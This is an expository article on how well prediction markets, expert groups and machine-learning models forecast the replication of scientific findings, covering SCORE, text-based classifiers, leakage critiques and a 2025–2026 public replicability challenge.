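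Because the markets were optimistic, low prices were more informative than high ones. The markets predicted that 31 findings would fail to replicate, and 28 of them did fail. Of the 72 they predicted would replicate, 25 failed. Gordon and colleagues note that some of these 25 may be real effects that the replications in the two earliest projects were too small to detect.

On average, 65% of the total reduction in the prices' error came in the first hour of trading, and 90% came within a week.

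Much of the traders' accuracy on these findings could have been achieved using only the original p-value in each paper. A p-value measures how unusual a result would be if there were no effect, and a low one is stronger evidence of an effect. Of the findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less, 74% replicated, compared with 28% of the rest, which implies 34 out of 46 and 16 out of 57. Someone who predicted success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right on 34 + 41 = 75 findings, the same number as the markets. The market prices were still more informative than this two-way split, since their correlation with the outcomes was 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the p-value groups.

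### Three thousand papers

SCORE collected human forecasts on a far larger scale. Its Replication Markets team ran surveys and markets on 3,000 papers, and its repliCATS team assessed the same papers through group discussion. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) checked the forecasts against 37 high-powered replications. Median AUC was 0.76 for both methods, and median accuracy was 73% for the markets and 68% for the groups.

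Other accounts of the same work give higher figures. The Center for Open Science announced success rates of 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets "by best performing metric". These appear to be the tops of the ranges in Mody and colleagues' abstract, with the two methods swapped. The abstract gives accuracies of 68% to 76% for the markets and 59% to 78% for the groups. In the blog post *Score*, Jones (2026), a reporter for *Nature*, also described 76–78% as what people achieved "at their best".

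With 37 replications, 78% means 29 right, 76% means 28 and 73% means 27, so these scores differ by at most two replications. Choosing the best of many scoring or aggregation methods after seeing the outcomes also makes a forecaster look more accurate than it is. The medians are therefore fairer figures, but they are still uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for 27 right out of 37 runs from about 57% to 85%. The New York Times reported that experts were right about three-quarters of the time on 132 replications, but did not explain how that set relates to the 37.

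*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026), a wider comparison within SCORE, found only modest correlations between replicability and the various human and machine predictions of it, with a median of 0.23 and a range of −0.10 to 0.47. If forecasts for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.23 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.63, and 0.47 to about 0.77. The AUC of 0.76 from the 37 replications would be near the top of that range. The median combines human and machine predictions, so it does not estimate human skill, but it is a reason to treat 0.76 as uncertain.

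These results are also lower than some of the organisers had hoped. Twardy (2021), who led Replication Markets, thought that 80–90% accuracy should be possible, partly because earlier markets were one-off events that gave traders no feedback. Simple models based on p-values or the text of a paper had also done nearly as well as the markets while making different predictions, so a combination might do better. Whether feedback helps has not been fairly tested. Gordon (2021), in *Estimating credibility of science claims*, explains that pandemic restrictions delayed the replications, so the results were still missing after the team had collected its forecasts.

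### Forecasting famous findings

Replication projects usually draw on recent papers. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covers older and better-known work in social psychology and decision making. The median original article had over 1,000 citations. Students at the University of Hong Kong carried out the replications, often with early-career researchers who later checked the analyses.

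Traders completed a survey before trading. Each received $50 to bet with. They could buy or sell directly, or enter a probability and let the software suggest a trade that would move the price towards it.

Of the 28 findings, 16 replicated (57%). The market and the survey each predicted 18 correctly (64%), only two more than someone who always predicted replication. The Brier scores were 0.22 for the market and 0.24 for the survey, while forecasting 57% every time would have scored 0.245. The forecasters were again too optimistic, as the average market price implied a 70% chance of replication.

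Famous findings may be harder to judge because people have read about them for years as established facts. But 28 findings are too few to show that forecasters do worse on classics than on recent papers. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.08 in the first round of 12 studies and 0.56 in the second round of 16, a difference that chance could explain. Eight of the studies were also harder to forecast because they counted as replicated only if a set number of their several results replicated.

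### Beginners and experts

Marcoci and colleagues tested whether experience in judging research helps. They chose 100 claims from social-science preprints (papers posted before peer review) written about COVID-19 early in the pandemic. The experienced group were 98 people who had worked with repliCATS before, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers. The beginners were 88 undergraduates at one American university. The experienced group averaged 11.9 out of 22 on a quiz about statistics and research practices, compared with 6.6 for the beginners.

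Of the 29 claims with adequate replications, 19 replicated. After discussion, individual beginners were right on 69% of claims and experienced participants on 61%. When the team combined each group's estimates, beginners were right on 66% and experienced participants on 64%. Someone who predicted that every claim would replicate would have been right on 66%.

Discussion helped the beginners' groups, which had been right on 59% of claims in the first round, but the experienced groups' accuracy fell from 69% to 64%. Expertise may matter more than these results suggest, because few participants knew the subjects they were judging. Specialists are hard to find for topics such as pandemic humour in Italy. The experienced groups also did worse on replications that used existing data rather than new data, which made up about half of the total.

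A separate team ran a market on the same claims but opened trading at 0.80, 0.40 or 0.30, depending on the original p-value, instead of at 0.50. The opening prices were right on 22 of the 29 claims and the final prices on 20. That difference of two claims could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the traders improved on the p-values.

This study's published accuracy scores use the average absolute gap between forecast and outcome. Unlike the Brier score, that measure gives forecasters better scores for exaggerating their confidence. Someone who gave every claim a 100% chance of replicating would have had an average gap of 0.34, slightly better than any of the methods tested, but also a Brier score of 0.34, far worse than always saying 50%.

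People without scientific training can also do fairly well on suitable material. Marcoci and colleagues describe an experiment by Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) in which 233 members of the public and first-year students judged 27 social-science studies. Those who read only a plain description were right 59% of the time, while those who were also told the strength of the statistical evidence were right 67% of the time. Much of the useful information seems to be in the strength of the evidence, which people without scientific training can use once it is explained.

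Market prices were right on 75 of 103 findings in the pooled projects, 27 of 37 in SCORE, 18 of 28 classics and 20 of 29 preprint claims. Together, that is 140 of 197, or 71% (95% confidence interval about 64% to 77%), which is a rough benchmark. An automated forecaster of single findings should be compared with this figure, with an AUC of about 0.76, and with forecasts based on p-values alone.

### Forecasts in medicine

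Biomedical researchers have done worse, though the samples are small. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked cancer researchers to forecast replications of mouse experiments from the cancer biology project. According to Marcoci and colleagues, the experts averaged about 90 papers each. They were right only 30% of the time about whether a replication would find a statistically significant effect in the original direction, and 59% of the time about whether the effect would be at least as large as the original.

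None of the five experiments replicated, so always predicting failure would have scored 100%. The study therefore measures how optimistic the experts were, but it cannot show whether they could tell which experiments would replicate.

Forecasts of clinical trials are closer to what a fragility estimate needs, since medical reversals come from trials. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (2021), Benjamin, Kimmelman and colleagues asked 137 cancer doctors whether ongoing trials in their own specialty would meet their main goals. On average, the doctors expected about the right number of successes. But their mean Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%, and their forecasts barely separated successful trials from failed ones.

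People running a trial know more about it than outsiders do, but they also have more reason to hope it succeeds. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin and colleagues (2022) surveyed lead investigators about their own trials. The investigators' forecasts of the main result ranked trials fairly well (AUC 0.76), but the probabilities were too high. Their Brier score was 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. Correcting such forecasts using past results might make them useful.

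Neither study focused on established practices. Doctors who cannot predict whether a new drug will work might still recognise a weak argument for an old one, or they might find it even harder to doubt a treatment they prescribe every day. Nobody has measured how well doctors do on a fair set of reversed and upheld practices like the one described earlier.

### Why markets suit consensus claims poorly

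The closest test of forecasting whether established ideas hold up is a study by Viganola and colleagues (2021), cited by Marcoci and colleagues. It covered 22 tests from another DARPA programme, which examined whether established theories held in new settings and were not direct replications. Forecasts from both markets and surveys were right only half the time.

Markets on consensus claims can also take longer to settle than replication markets, which settle within a year or two. A market on a medical consensus might have to stay open for ten years until a trial is finished. Suppose one contract pays $1 if a claim is overturned within ten years, and an opposite contract pays $1 if it is not. A well-informed trader thinks the chance of overturning is 5% and could earn 4% a year elsewhere, so a dollar in ten years is worth about 68 cents to this trader today. The "overturned" contract is worth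 buying only if it costs less than 0.05 × 0.68, or about 3 cents, and the opposite contract only if it costs less than 0.95 × 0.68, or about 64 cents. If the two prices add up to $1, the trader has no reason to buy either contract while the "overturned" price is between 3 and 36 cents.

The price could therefore stay anywhere between 3% and 36%, and this trader would have no reason to correct it. That range includes almost every plausible fragility estimate for an established claim. Investing the stakes at the market rate would remove most of the problem. Replication projects avoid it by giving participants the money to trade with, but few people will study a claim carefully for a payment ten years away.

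Traders can also sell before the contract settles. This shortens the wait, but their profit then depends on what other traders believe at the time of the sale. A sceptic who expects colleagues to remain confident in a claim for a decade has little reason to buy.

Most claims never get a decisive test, even if traders are willing to wait. SCORE had forecasts for 3,000 papers but only 37 replications in the final comparison. For the COVID-19 preprints, the organisers cancelled the contracts on untested claims and increased the payouts on the tested ones to compensate. If only one claim in 80 will be tested, its contracts must pay 80 times as much to keep the expected reward the same, which makes each contract much like a lottery ticket, with a small chance of a large payout.

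Cancelling contracts on untested claims also turns the price into the probability that a claim fails if it is tested, which is only the second factor in a fragility estimate. The organisers would need another forecast for the chance that test results appear by the deadline. If researchers test claims because they have new doubts about them, the price will also be higher than the chance that a claim would fail if it were picked for testing at random.

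A *decision market* deals with part of this problem by letting prices determine which claims researchers test. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on 41 online experiments. The traders knew that the 12 experiments with the highest prices and the 12 with the lowest would be repeated, along with two chosen at random. The replication rate was 83% for the top 12 and 33% for the bottom 12. This works when a replication costs a few thousand dollars, but no organiser could promise a trial like the WHI's for each of the 12 least trusted medical practices.

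The most serious difficulty is that the traders may share the consensus, and a market can only combine information that somebody already has. Most cardiologists in 1996 had read the same observational studies of hormones, so their agreement provided little evidence beyond those studies. A few people had noticed that healthier women chose the treatment, but in a market they would have needed money and confidence to move the price against everyone else. Prices were also too high on average in the pooled replication markets and in the market on classic findings, though not in the one on COVID-19 preprints. Researchers may therefore often give published results too much credit, and they may be even more confident in claims they rely on at work.

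### Scoring forecasters against one another

If nobody will learn the true answer for years, organisers can score forecasters against their peers' answers. Replication Markets did this in its surveys, using a method called *surrogate scoring*. In the preprint study, it ranked participants on each batch of ten claims and paid the top four $80, $40, $20 and $20 without waiting for a replication.

The method treats the peers' combined answer as a faulty measurement of the truth and corrects for its errors. In a simplified version, let S(f, 1) be the Brier penalty for forecast *f* if the event happens and S(f, 0) the penalty if it does not. Let e₁ be the chance that the peers are wrong when the event happens, and e₀ the chance that they are wrong when it does not. If the peers predict the event, the forecaster's penalty is

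[(1 − e₀) × S(f, 1) − e₁ × S(f, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

If they predict the opposite, the two outcomes and the two error rates swap places.

For example, suppose the peers are wrong 20% of the time, whether or not a claim will be overturned, and a forecaster gives a 90% chance that it will be. The penalty is −0.26 if the peers agree and 1.08 if they disagree. If the claim will be overturned, the peers predict this 80% of the time, so the average penalty is 0.8 × (−0.26) + 0.2 × 1.08, or about 0.01. This matches the Brier penalty for a correct forecast of 90%. Over many claims, the method can therefore estimate true Brier scores without using any actual outcomes.

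Finding good forecasters may also help. When the market team kept only the answers of the five top-ranked people on each preprint claim, accuracy was 76%, compared with 72% for the whole survey, a difference of one claim out of 29.

But the organisers must estimate the peers' error rates from how often the peers agree with one another, which works only if their errors are largely independent. If they all make the same mistake, their agreement looks like accuracy. For example, nine of ten cardiologists in 1996 might have given the claim about hormones a 5% chance of being overturned, while the tenth gave it 60%. If the organisers inferred from this that the majority was almost never wrong, they would have given each member of the majority a penalty of about 0.0025 and the sceptic one of 0.36. Scored against the WHI result, the penalties would have been 0.9025 and 0.16.

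Peer scoring would thus have rewarded the nine and discouraged the sceptic on the kind of claim where a sceptic is most valuable. Participants who understood the method would also have learned to predict their colleagues' answers.

A structured group has one advantage over a survey, because participants write down their reasons. In a survey of ten people, a lone sceptic's forecast makes up only a tenth of the average, but in a discussion the other nine would have to read the sceptic's argument that hormone users were healthier to begin with. They might still reject it, and the experienced groups in the preprint study gained nothing from discussion. Even then, organisers could keep the argument and check later whether it identified a flaw shared by all the supporting studies. They could also recruit people from outside the field, such as statisticians with no stake in the treatment, whose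 mistakes are less likely to match those of the specialists.

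## Models trained on the features of papers

Markets and discussion groups need many people to read each paper, but a statistical model, once built, can score thousands of papers with little extra work. From 2019 onwards, several teams reported models that roughly matched people at predicting whether single findings would replicate. SCORE then tested three automated systems on a wider range of claims, and none could separate the claims that replicated from those that did not.

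### From a paper to a probability

Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues described a typical early model in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019). They started with 131 replications with known results from Nosek's psychology project, the economics project and two rounds of Many Labs, in which many laboratories repeat the same experiments. They counted a replication as successful if it found a significant effect in the original direction. By that rule, 56 succeeded and 75 failed.

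The team then recorded as many properties of each study as they could. Some were statistical, such as the p-value, the sample size, the effect size and whether the claim was about an interaction, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Others described the paper, such as its length and citations, or its authors, such as their past success. A few described the planned replication, such as whether it would take place in the same country.

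These properties are the inputs to a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled cases how to sort new ones. The team tried several classifiers and got the best results from a *random forest*, which averages the answers of many decision trees. A tree might split the studies first by sample size and then by whether the claim is about an interaction. These splits put a new study in a group of similar past studies, and the tree's answer depends on how many of those replicated. Each tree uses a random subset of the inputs, so the trees make different mistakes and averaging cancels some of them.

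A model tends to score better on the cases it learned from than on new ones, because it can memorise their quirks. *Cross-validation* avoids this by testing the model on cases withheld from training. Altmejd and colleagues trained their model on 80% of the studies, scored its forecasts on the other 20%, and repeated this with different splits. They chose the random forest's settings using a second round of cross-validation within the training portion. However, they also used the scores on the withheld cases to choose the random forest over other models, which slightly inflates its reported performance.

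The forest was right on 70% of the hidden cases, with an AUC of 0.77. Always predicting failure would have been right on 57%. For a stricter test, the team registered forecasts for the 21 experiments from *Science* and *Nature*, none of which the model had seen. The model was right on 15 (71%), with an AUC of 0.73. Always predicting success would have been right on 13, and the prediction market was right on 18. The 95% confidence interval for 15 out of 21 runs from about 50% to 86%, so the test is too small to show whether the model's accuracy was closer to the market's or to that of always predicting success.

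The model was worse at predicting the size of the replicated effect relative to the original. It explained 19% of the variation in cross-validation but 7% in the new experiments, which suggests that some of what it had learned was specific to the experiments it was trained on.

No model could predict replication results with 100% accuracy. If a replication has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, even someone who knows exactly which effects are real will wrongly predict the result for about one in ten of them.

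### Models that read the text

Other researchers trained models on the wording of papers. *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yang, 2019) presented a model trained on 96 replicated studies and tested on 317 others. Yang published another paper with Wu Youyou and Brian Uzzi in 2020. *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023) used a larger training set of 388 papers to score most of psychology's leading journals.

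A model of this kind first uses a program called word2vec to give each word a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. It then combines the lists for all the words in a paper into a numerical summary of its language, giving more weight to words distinctive of that paper. A classifier learns which summaries go with successful replications. Wu and colleagues removed p-values and sample sizes from the text, so the model had to rely on the words.

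Researchers applied the model to 14,126 psychology articles. According to Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the “Replication Crisis”* (2023), the average score was 0.42, which the researchers interpreted as a 42% chance of replicating. Experiments averaged about 39% and other kinds of study about 50%. Articles that had received more media attention had lower scores.

All of these figures are forecasts, since nobody repeated the 14,126 studies. A classifier's average score tends to stay close to the success rate in its training set, and in a similar set of 299 replications, 42% succeeded. The average may therefore reflect which studies researchers had chosen to repeat as much as how replicable psychology research is.

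Uzzi also told Kellogg Insight that the numerical values in papers "were basically uncorrelated with replication". This is hard to reconcile with the random forest, whose three most important inputs were the p-value, the effect size and the original study's statistical power. It is also hard to reconcile with the pooled prediction markets, where findings with very low p-values replicated far more often than the rest.

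Two groups of critics published letters about Wu and colleagues' 2023 paper. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (Mottelson and Kontogiorgos, 2023) rebuilt the model and got an AUC of 0.68, compared with the reported 0.74. It also found 37 duplicate entries among the 388 training papers, and three papers labelled both as replicated and as not replicated. If one copy of a paper is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model is tested on a paper whose label it was trained on.

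This is a form of *leakage*, which is any way a forecaster gets access to the outcome before being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in at least 294 studies across 17 fields. When they removed it from studies that forecast civil wars, complex models no longer outperformed older methods. The text model still had predictive power after Mottelson and Kontogiorgos removed the duplicates and adjusted the method, with an AUC of 0.76.

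They also found that the model's scores were significantly correlated with 75 of 220 measures of writing style, a harder problem to fix than the first. Chance alone would produce about 11 such correlations. Five remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Wu and colleagues had assigned papers to subfields mainly by journal, so a journal's house style could raise or lower the estimated replication rate of a whole subfield.

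The psychologist Molly Crockett led the other letter, and two of its co-authors explained their objections in *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*. The training papers came mostly from prestigious journals and reported studies important enough for someone to repeat, so the model's accuracy on them might not hold for thousands of other papers. Researchers could also raise their scores by changing their wording without improving their studies. This was a real risk because Uzzi's team was planning a website where authors could score a manuscript before submitting it.

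Wu, Yang and Uzzi answered both letters in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos* (2023), defending the value of machine learning for research on replication. Crockett's two co-authors thought the reply avoided their main points. They acknowledged that the team had trained the model on one subfield and tested it on another, but objected that all the subfields came from the same narrow set of studies.

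Writing style may still help predict whether a paper will replicate. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, assembled the collection of 299 replications mentioned above and controlled for topic, statistics, authors and details of the replication. Adding the text raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.72. The gain is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.06 across random test sets, but the text helped in 70% of 10,000 random splits.

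When they trained the model on articles from before 2012 and tested it on 63 newer ones, the gain was much larger, from 0.67 to 0.82. Reports of studies that replicated tended to be detailed and confident, while reports of studies that failed to replicate were vaguer and more positive in tone, perhaps because authors with weaker results try harder to persuade.

### A rule with one input

The p-value rule from the previous section, which predicts success if the original p-value is 0.005 or less, needs no training. It matched the markets' accuracy on the 103 pooled findings, and its AUC was 0.73.

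| Predictor | Findings | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p-value rule** | 103 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Random forest, cross-validated | 131 | 70% | 0.77 |
| Random forest, new experiments | 21 | 71% | 0.73 |
| Text model, as published | 388 | 68% | 0.74 |
| Text model, without duplicates | 348 | 70% | 0.76 |
| Herzenstein and colleagues, without text | 299 | not given | 0.70 |
| Herzenstein and colleagues, with text | 299 | not given | 0.72 |

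The rows cover overlapping but different findings, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little. The models may do slightly better than the rule, because Altmejd and colleagues found that their random forest was less accurate when given only the p-value and effect size. But any advantage is small considering how much more information the models use, and the rule cannot overfit because it isn't fitted to data.

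The rule has also had bad results. *Prediction Markets of Replicability*, a blog post, applied it to 41 findings from the first psychology markets. The rule was right on 26, the same number as always predicting failure, while the markets were right on 29. It was right on 18 of 22 findings in the first batch but only 8 of 19 in the second.

### The three SCORE systems

SCORE paid three teams to build automated systems. The programme had human forecasts for thousands of claims but few replication results, and the teams designed their systems to predict the experts' assessments. If experts can forecast replications, a program that can imitate them should be able to as well.

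**Synthetic Markets**, from Pennsylvania State University, replaces the people in a prediction market with small trading programs. *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version. Software first extracts 41 features from a paper: 13 about citations and references, 10 about its subject matter and how other papers cite it, 7 about its statistics, 6 about the journal and 5 about the authors.

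Each trader starts from the features of one past paper and buys only "will replicate" or only "will not replicate" contracts, depending on whether that paper replicated. When the market considers a new paper, the traders whose starting papers resemble it buy contracts. The price moves by the same logarithmic rule as in human markets. Traders become more or less willing to buy as the price changes, and the final price is the forecast.

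After each round of training on papers with known outcomes, the program keeps only the profitable traders and makes new ones by mixing and slightly altering their settings. *Integrating measures of replicability into scholarly search* (2023) describes a later version, in which the program selects the five most profitable traders and makes new ones from the top three.

In cross-validation on 192 papers from five replication projects, the early version was right on 89% of the 68 papers it scored. It didn't score the other 124 because no trader had seen anything similar enough to them. Guessing those by coin toss would have given an overall accuracy of about 64%.

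The approaches in **MACROSCORE**, from the University of Southern California, and **A+**, from the company TwoSix Technologies, include models based on interpretable features, reasoning over *knowledge graphs*, and *semantic parsing*. Neither system uses markets. A model with interpretable features works much like the random forest, but its designers choose inputs that a reader can understand and check. A knowledge graph stores facts as links, for example between a paper, its authors, its method and the papers it cites, so a program can use a claim's connections as well as its text. Semantic parsing turns sentences into structured statements, which a program can use to identify a paper's main claim and the evidence offered for it, and to represent the structure of its argument.

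*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) evaluated all three systems. Their scores matched the distribution of human judgements modestly well but did not distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not. The Center for Open Science reported that none was consistently effective and that the result was a reason for caution about earlier successes. Human forecasters in the same programme had a median AUC of 0.76. Later automated entries in a public competition did beat a constant forecast of 50%, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*.

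### Adding people to a software market

The Synthetic Markets team also let people trade alongside the software. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) tested this on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. For this experiment, they trained the software traders on 402 replication outcomes rather than on opinions.

In April 2023, before the outcomes were public, 97 researchers took part in the markets. They received the papers two days in advance, and each market ran for 12 hours. People had $25 to invest in each market. Each software trader had $500, which was meant to keep it from running out of money. For economics, sociology and psychology, the team also ran markets with people only.

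Of the 30 claims, 17 replicated. The published prices make it possible to score all 30 together.

| | Software only | People and software | 57% for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 17 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.249 | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The software-only prices all fell between 0.61 and 0.76, so that market predicted success for every claim. Prices in the mixed market varied more, but its Brier score was no better than that of always forecasting the base rate. Both AUCs are slightly above chance, but with 30 claims each has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so they are weak evidence of skill.

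On the 15 claims that also had people-only markets, the people's prices were right on 9, the software's on 8 and the mixed market's on 7, so combining people and software did not visibly help.

Chakravorti and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion by comparing the average gap between price and outcome in each field. By that measure, the mixed markets did better than the software in four fields and worse in marketing and education. A group review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, objected that five claims per field are too few to support a ranking. In economics, for example, the mixed market's gap was 0.411 and the people's was 0.414. The reviewers, who used AI models to help write the review, pointed out that beating a market that always predicts success is weak evidence of value.

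These rankings are fragile. In sociology, the result depends on one claim for which the published table lists a people-only price of 0.23 but a prediction of "replicated", which cannot both be right. If the price was 0.23, the people's average gap in sociology was 0.54, much worse than the mixed market's 0.42. If the price was 0.77, their gap was 0.43, almost the same as the mixed market's.

### Why the early accuracy did not carry over

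Learning from opinions can explain only part of SCORE's disappointing result, since software trained on real outcomes also did poorly on the 30 claims.

One likely cause is that there were few labelled cases and most came from two fields. Of the 402 outcomes used to train the software traders, 252 were from psychology, 99 from economics, 6 from political science and 5 from education. A model with 41 inputs cannot learn what a weak political science study looks like from 6 papers, so it has to apply what it learned from psychology.

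The same number can mean different things in different fields. A p-value of 0.001 from a laboratory experiment with 60 students implies a large effect. In a survey of 50,000 people, a tiny effect or a small bias in who answered can produce the same p-value. Most of the early models learned mainly from experiments, whereas many of the claims in SCORE, which drew papers from 62 journals, were based on existing data.

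Cross-validation hides this problem when it splits papers at random, because studies from the same project end up in both the training and the test set. Replication rates differ between projects, so a model can benefit from recognising the project. The rates ranged from 38% to 62% among the four projects in the pooled prediction markets. Someone who knew only these rates and predicted each project's more common outcome would have been right on 62 of the 103 findings (60%), with an AUC of 0.61. That is a sizeable part of the improvement from guessing (0.5) to 0.75, but knowing these rates would not help with predictions for a new project.

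A model can identify the project a study came from without being given its name, using the journal, the year, the subject or the style of writing. Altmejd and colleagues found that removing the labels for discipline barely changed their results, but noted that other inputs carry some of the same information. For instance, 44% of social psychology experiments tested interactions, compared with 27% of cognitive ones. A better test would leave out one whole project at a time, train on the others and check whether the model is still accurate on the one left out. The random forest passed one test of this kind, on the *Science* and *Nature* experiments, though these were also laboratory-style studies in social science.

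Training on opinions adds another limit. An AUC of 0.76 for the human forecasters corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 between their forecasts and the outcomes. Suppose a program's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with those forecasts, and it has picked up nothing about the outcomes that the people missed. Its correlation with the outcomes is then

0.5 × 0.45 ≈ 0.22

which corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.63. In a test with 40 replications, half of them successful, the 95% confidence interval around that figure would run from about 0.46 to 0.80. Such a program could easily appear to have no skill at all, so the SCORE systems may have had a little that the test was too small to detect. A program that imitates experts will also copy their mistakes, including their tendency to be too optimistic.

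All these models were built for single findings, and their inputs are poorly suited to consensus claims. A large study of hormones and heart disease in a leading journal, with thousands of participants and many citations, would probably have scored high. None of the 41 features in Synthetic Markets records whether researchers assigned the treatment at random, or whether studies with a different design agree. A model of consensus claims would need inputs like these, which describe the whole body of evidence, and would have to learn from claims that were themselves upheld or overturned. Few claims have been labeled this way. For example, Ruchon and colleagues had only 35 reversals to learn from.

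## A public competition to predict replication

SCORE's automated systems could not separate the claims that replicated from those that did not, but other teams might do better, especially if they trained on real outcomes. In 2025 the Center for Open Science launched the Predicting Replicability Challenge, which was open to anyone and funded by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation. It offered cash prizes for automated forecasts of replications whose results were still unpublished. The last of its three rounds closed in June 2026. Like nearly all earlier tests, the challenge concerned single findings and not consensus claims.

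### What the teams worked with

For each claim, teams received details of the article, the text of the result and, where available, an effect size and a p-value. They could also read the full paper. One claim was that people who see more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time. The paper reported the p-value only as below 0.05, but the Center for Open Science supplied a more exact value, 0.006. Another claim linked higher unemployment to more negative portrayals of the European Union. For that one, teams received no effect size and knew only that the p-value was below 0.001. Teams were apparently not told how large the planned replication would be, though a larger replication is more likely to detect a real effect.

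For each claim, teams submitted a probability from 0 to 1 that it would replicate. (A fragility estimate is the probability that it would not.) The Center for Open Science initially provided 300 outcomes from FORRT's database for training and added more later. Each team could enter up to three sets of forecasts per round, and only its best set counted towards the prizes.

Using unpublished outcomes kept the test fair, because a language model may have read about a well-known replication during training and would then be partly remembering the result. Rounds 1 and 2 used SCORE replications. Round 2 closed in early January 2026, and SCORE published its main results around the start of April. Round 3 used the Center's health-behaviour project, which was still under way. Like a person, a model could have read the original papers and any criticism of them, but not the replication results.

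The rules allowed any automated method. The Center mentioned language models, agents (language models that carry out a series of steps on their own) and other kinds of machine learning. Teams had to describe their methods publicly at the end but could keep the models themselves private. The Center's posts about the results don't break them down by method or name the language models behind the leading entries, so the published scores can't show whether language models did better than the older classifiers or whether a newer model would have helped.

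### The three rounds

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Source of outcomes | SCORE | SCORE | health behaviour |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| **Teams whose best entry beat 0.25** | **0** | **15** | **8** |
| Median AUC | 0.53 | 0.66 | not given |
| Median accuracy | 51% | 63% | not given |
| Replication rate, top-rated fifth | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
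| Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth | | 33% | 29% |

In round 1, all ten teams scored worse than a constant 50% forecast, which scores 0.25, but better than random numbers between 0 and 1, which score 0.33 on average.

Teams can lose to a constant forecast because variation that carries no information makes the score worse. Another way of splitting the Brier score makes this clear:

Brier score = ō(1 − ō) + (f̄ − ō)² + V(1 − 2b)

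Here ō is the share of claims that replicated, f̄ is the average forecast and V is the variance of the forecasts. The slope *b* is how many percentage points the replication rate rises, on average, for each one-point rise in the forecast. A well-calibrated forecaster has a slope of 1. If the slope is below one half, the forecaster would score better by forecasting f̄ for every claim.

In round 1, about half the claims replicated whether or not the teams had rated them highly, so the slope was close to zero. If a team's forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 points, V would be 0.04 and the team's score would be about 0.29.

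Round 2 went much better. The Center for Open Science found that replication rates rose fairly steadily with the forecasts, though they were still too extreme. Claims with forecasts below 30% replicated more often than predicted, and those with forecasts above 90% replicated less often. Median accuracy was 63%, only eight percentage points better than predicting that every claim would replicate.

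Part of the improvement probably came from better training data. Teams could now train on the 132 outcomes from round 1, which came from the same programme as the new claims. Seven new teams also joined, and the eight returning teams had time to improve their methods.

Both rounds may have included claims from the same papers. SCORE tested 274 claims from 164 papers, so if the 262 claims in rounds 1 and 2 came from that set, many shared a paper with another claim. The Center has not said in its posts whether it kept all of a paper's claims in the same round. If it did not, a model could have been trained on the outcome of one claim and then tested on another from the same paper.

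Round 3 was a stricter test because its claims came from a different project. Teams submitted forecasts for 46 claims, and the Center scored the 41 with completed replications. Six of the 15 teams were new. The forecasts still distinguished to some extent between claims that replicated and claims that didn't, but seven teams did worse than if they had forecast 50% for every claim.

### Why the scores worsened in round 3

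The Center for Open Science attributed the decline partly to the teams being less able to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't, but suggested that poor calibration mattered more. Claims that the teams rated as very likely to replicate replicated much less often than predicted. The teams had seen replication rates of 52% and 55% in the earlier rounds and may have expected a similar rate in health behaviour, where the rate was 46%.

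If replication rates rose in even steps from the bottom fifth of claims to the top fifth, the published figures give a resolution of roughly 0.025 in round 2 and 0.013 in round 3. Perfectly calibrated forecasts at those resolutions would have scored about 0.222 and 0.236. An average forecast nine percentage points too high adds 0.09², or about 0.008, which brings the round 3 score to 0.244. A little overconfidence is then enough to raise a team's score above 0.25.

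By this estimate, the loss of resolution worsened the forecasts slightly more than the wrong base rate did. The Center's explanation is still plausible, because calibration error also includes the overconfidence at the top of the scale.

The lower replication rate may be partly due to chance. Of the 41 claims, 19 replicated. If the true rate in health behaviour were 54%, about the same as in the first two rounds, a result of 19 or fewer would occur about one time in five. The health-behaviour replications are also designed to have less statistical power than SCORE's typically had, so some of the difference may come from their design rather than from the field. The full set of outcomes, due this month, will give a firmer rate.

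The same problem could be much worse in medicine. Suppose a model has learned from social science that about half of claims fail, and someone uses it to forecast trials of established medical practices. In the larger catalogue of reversals, 24% of such practices failed. If the model's forecasts of failure still average 50%, this bias adds (0.50 − 0.24)², or 0.068, to its mean squared error. That is more than five times the estimated resolution in round 3, so the model would score far worse than someone who gave every practice a 24% chance of failing.

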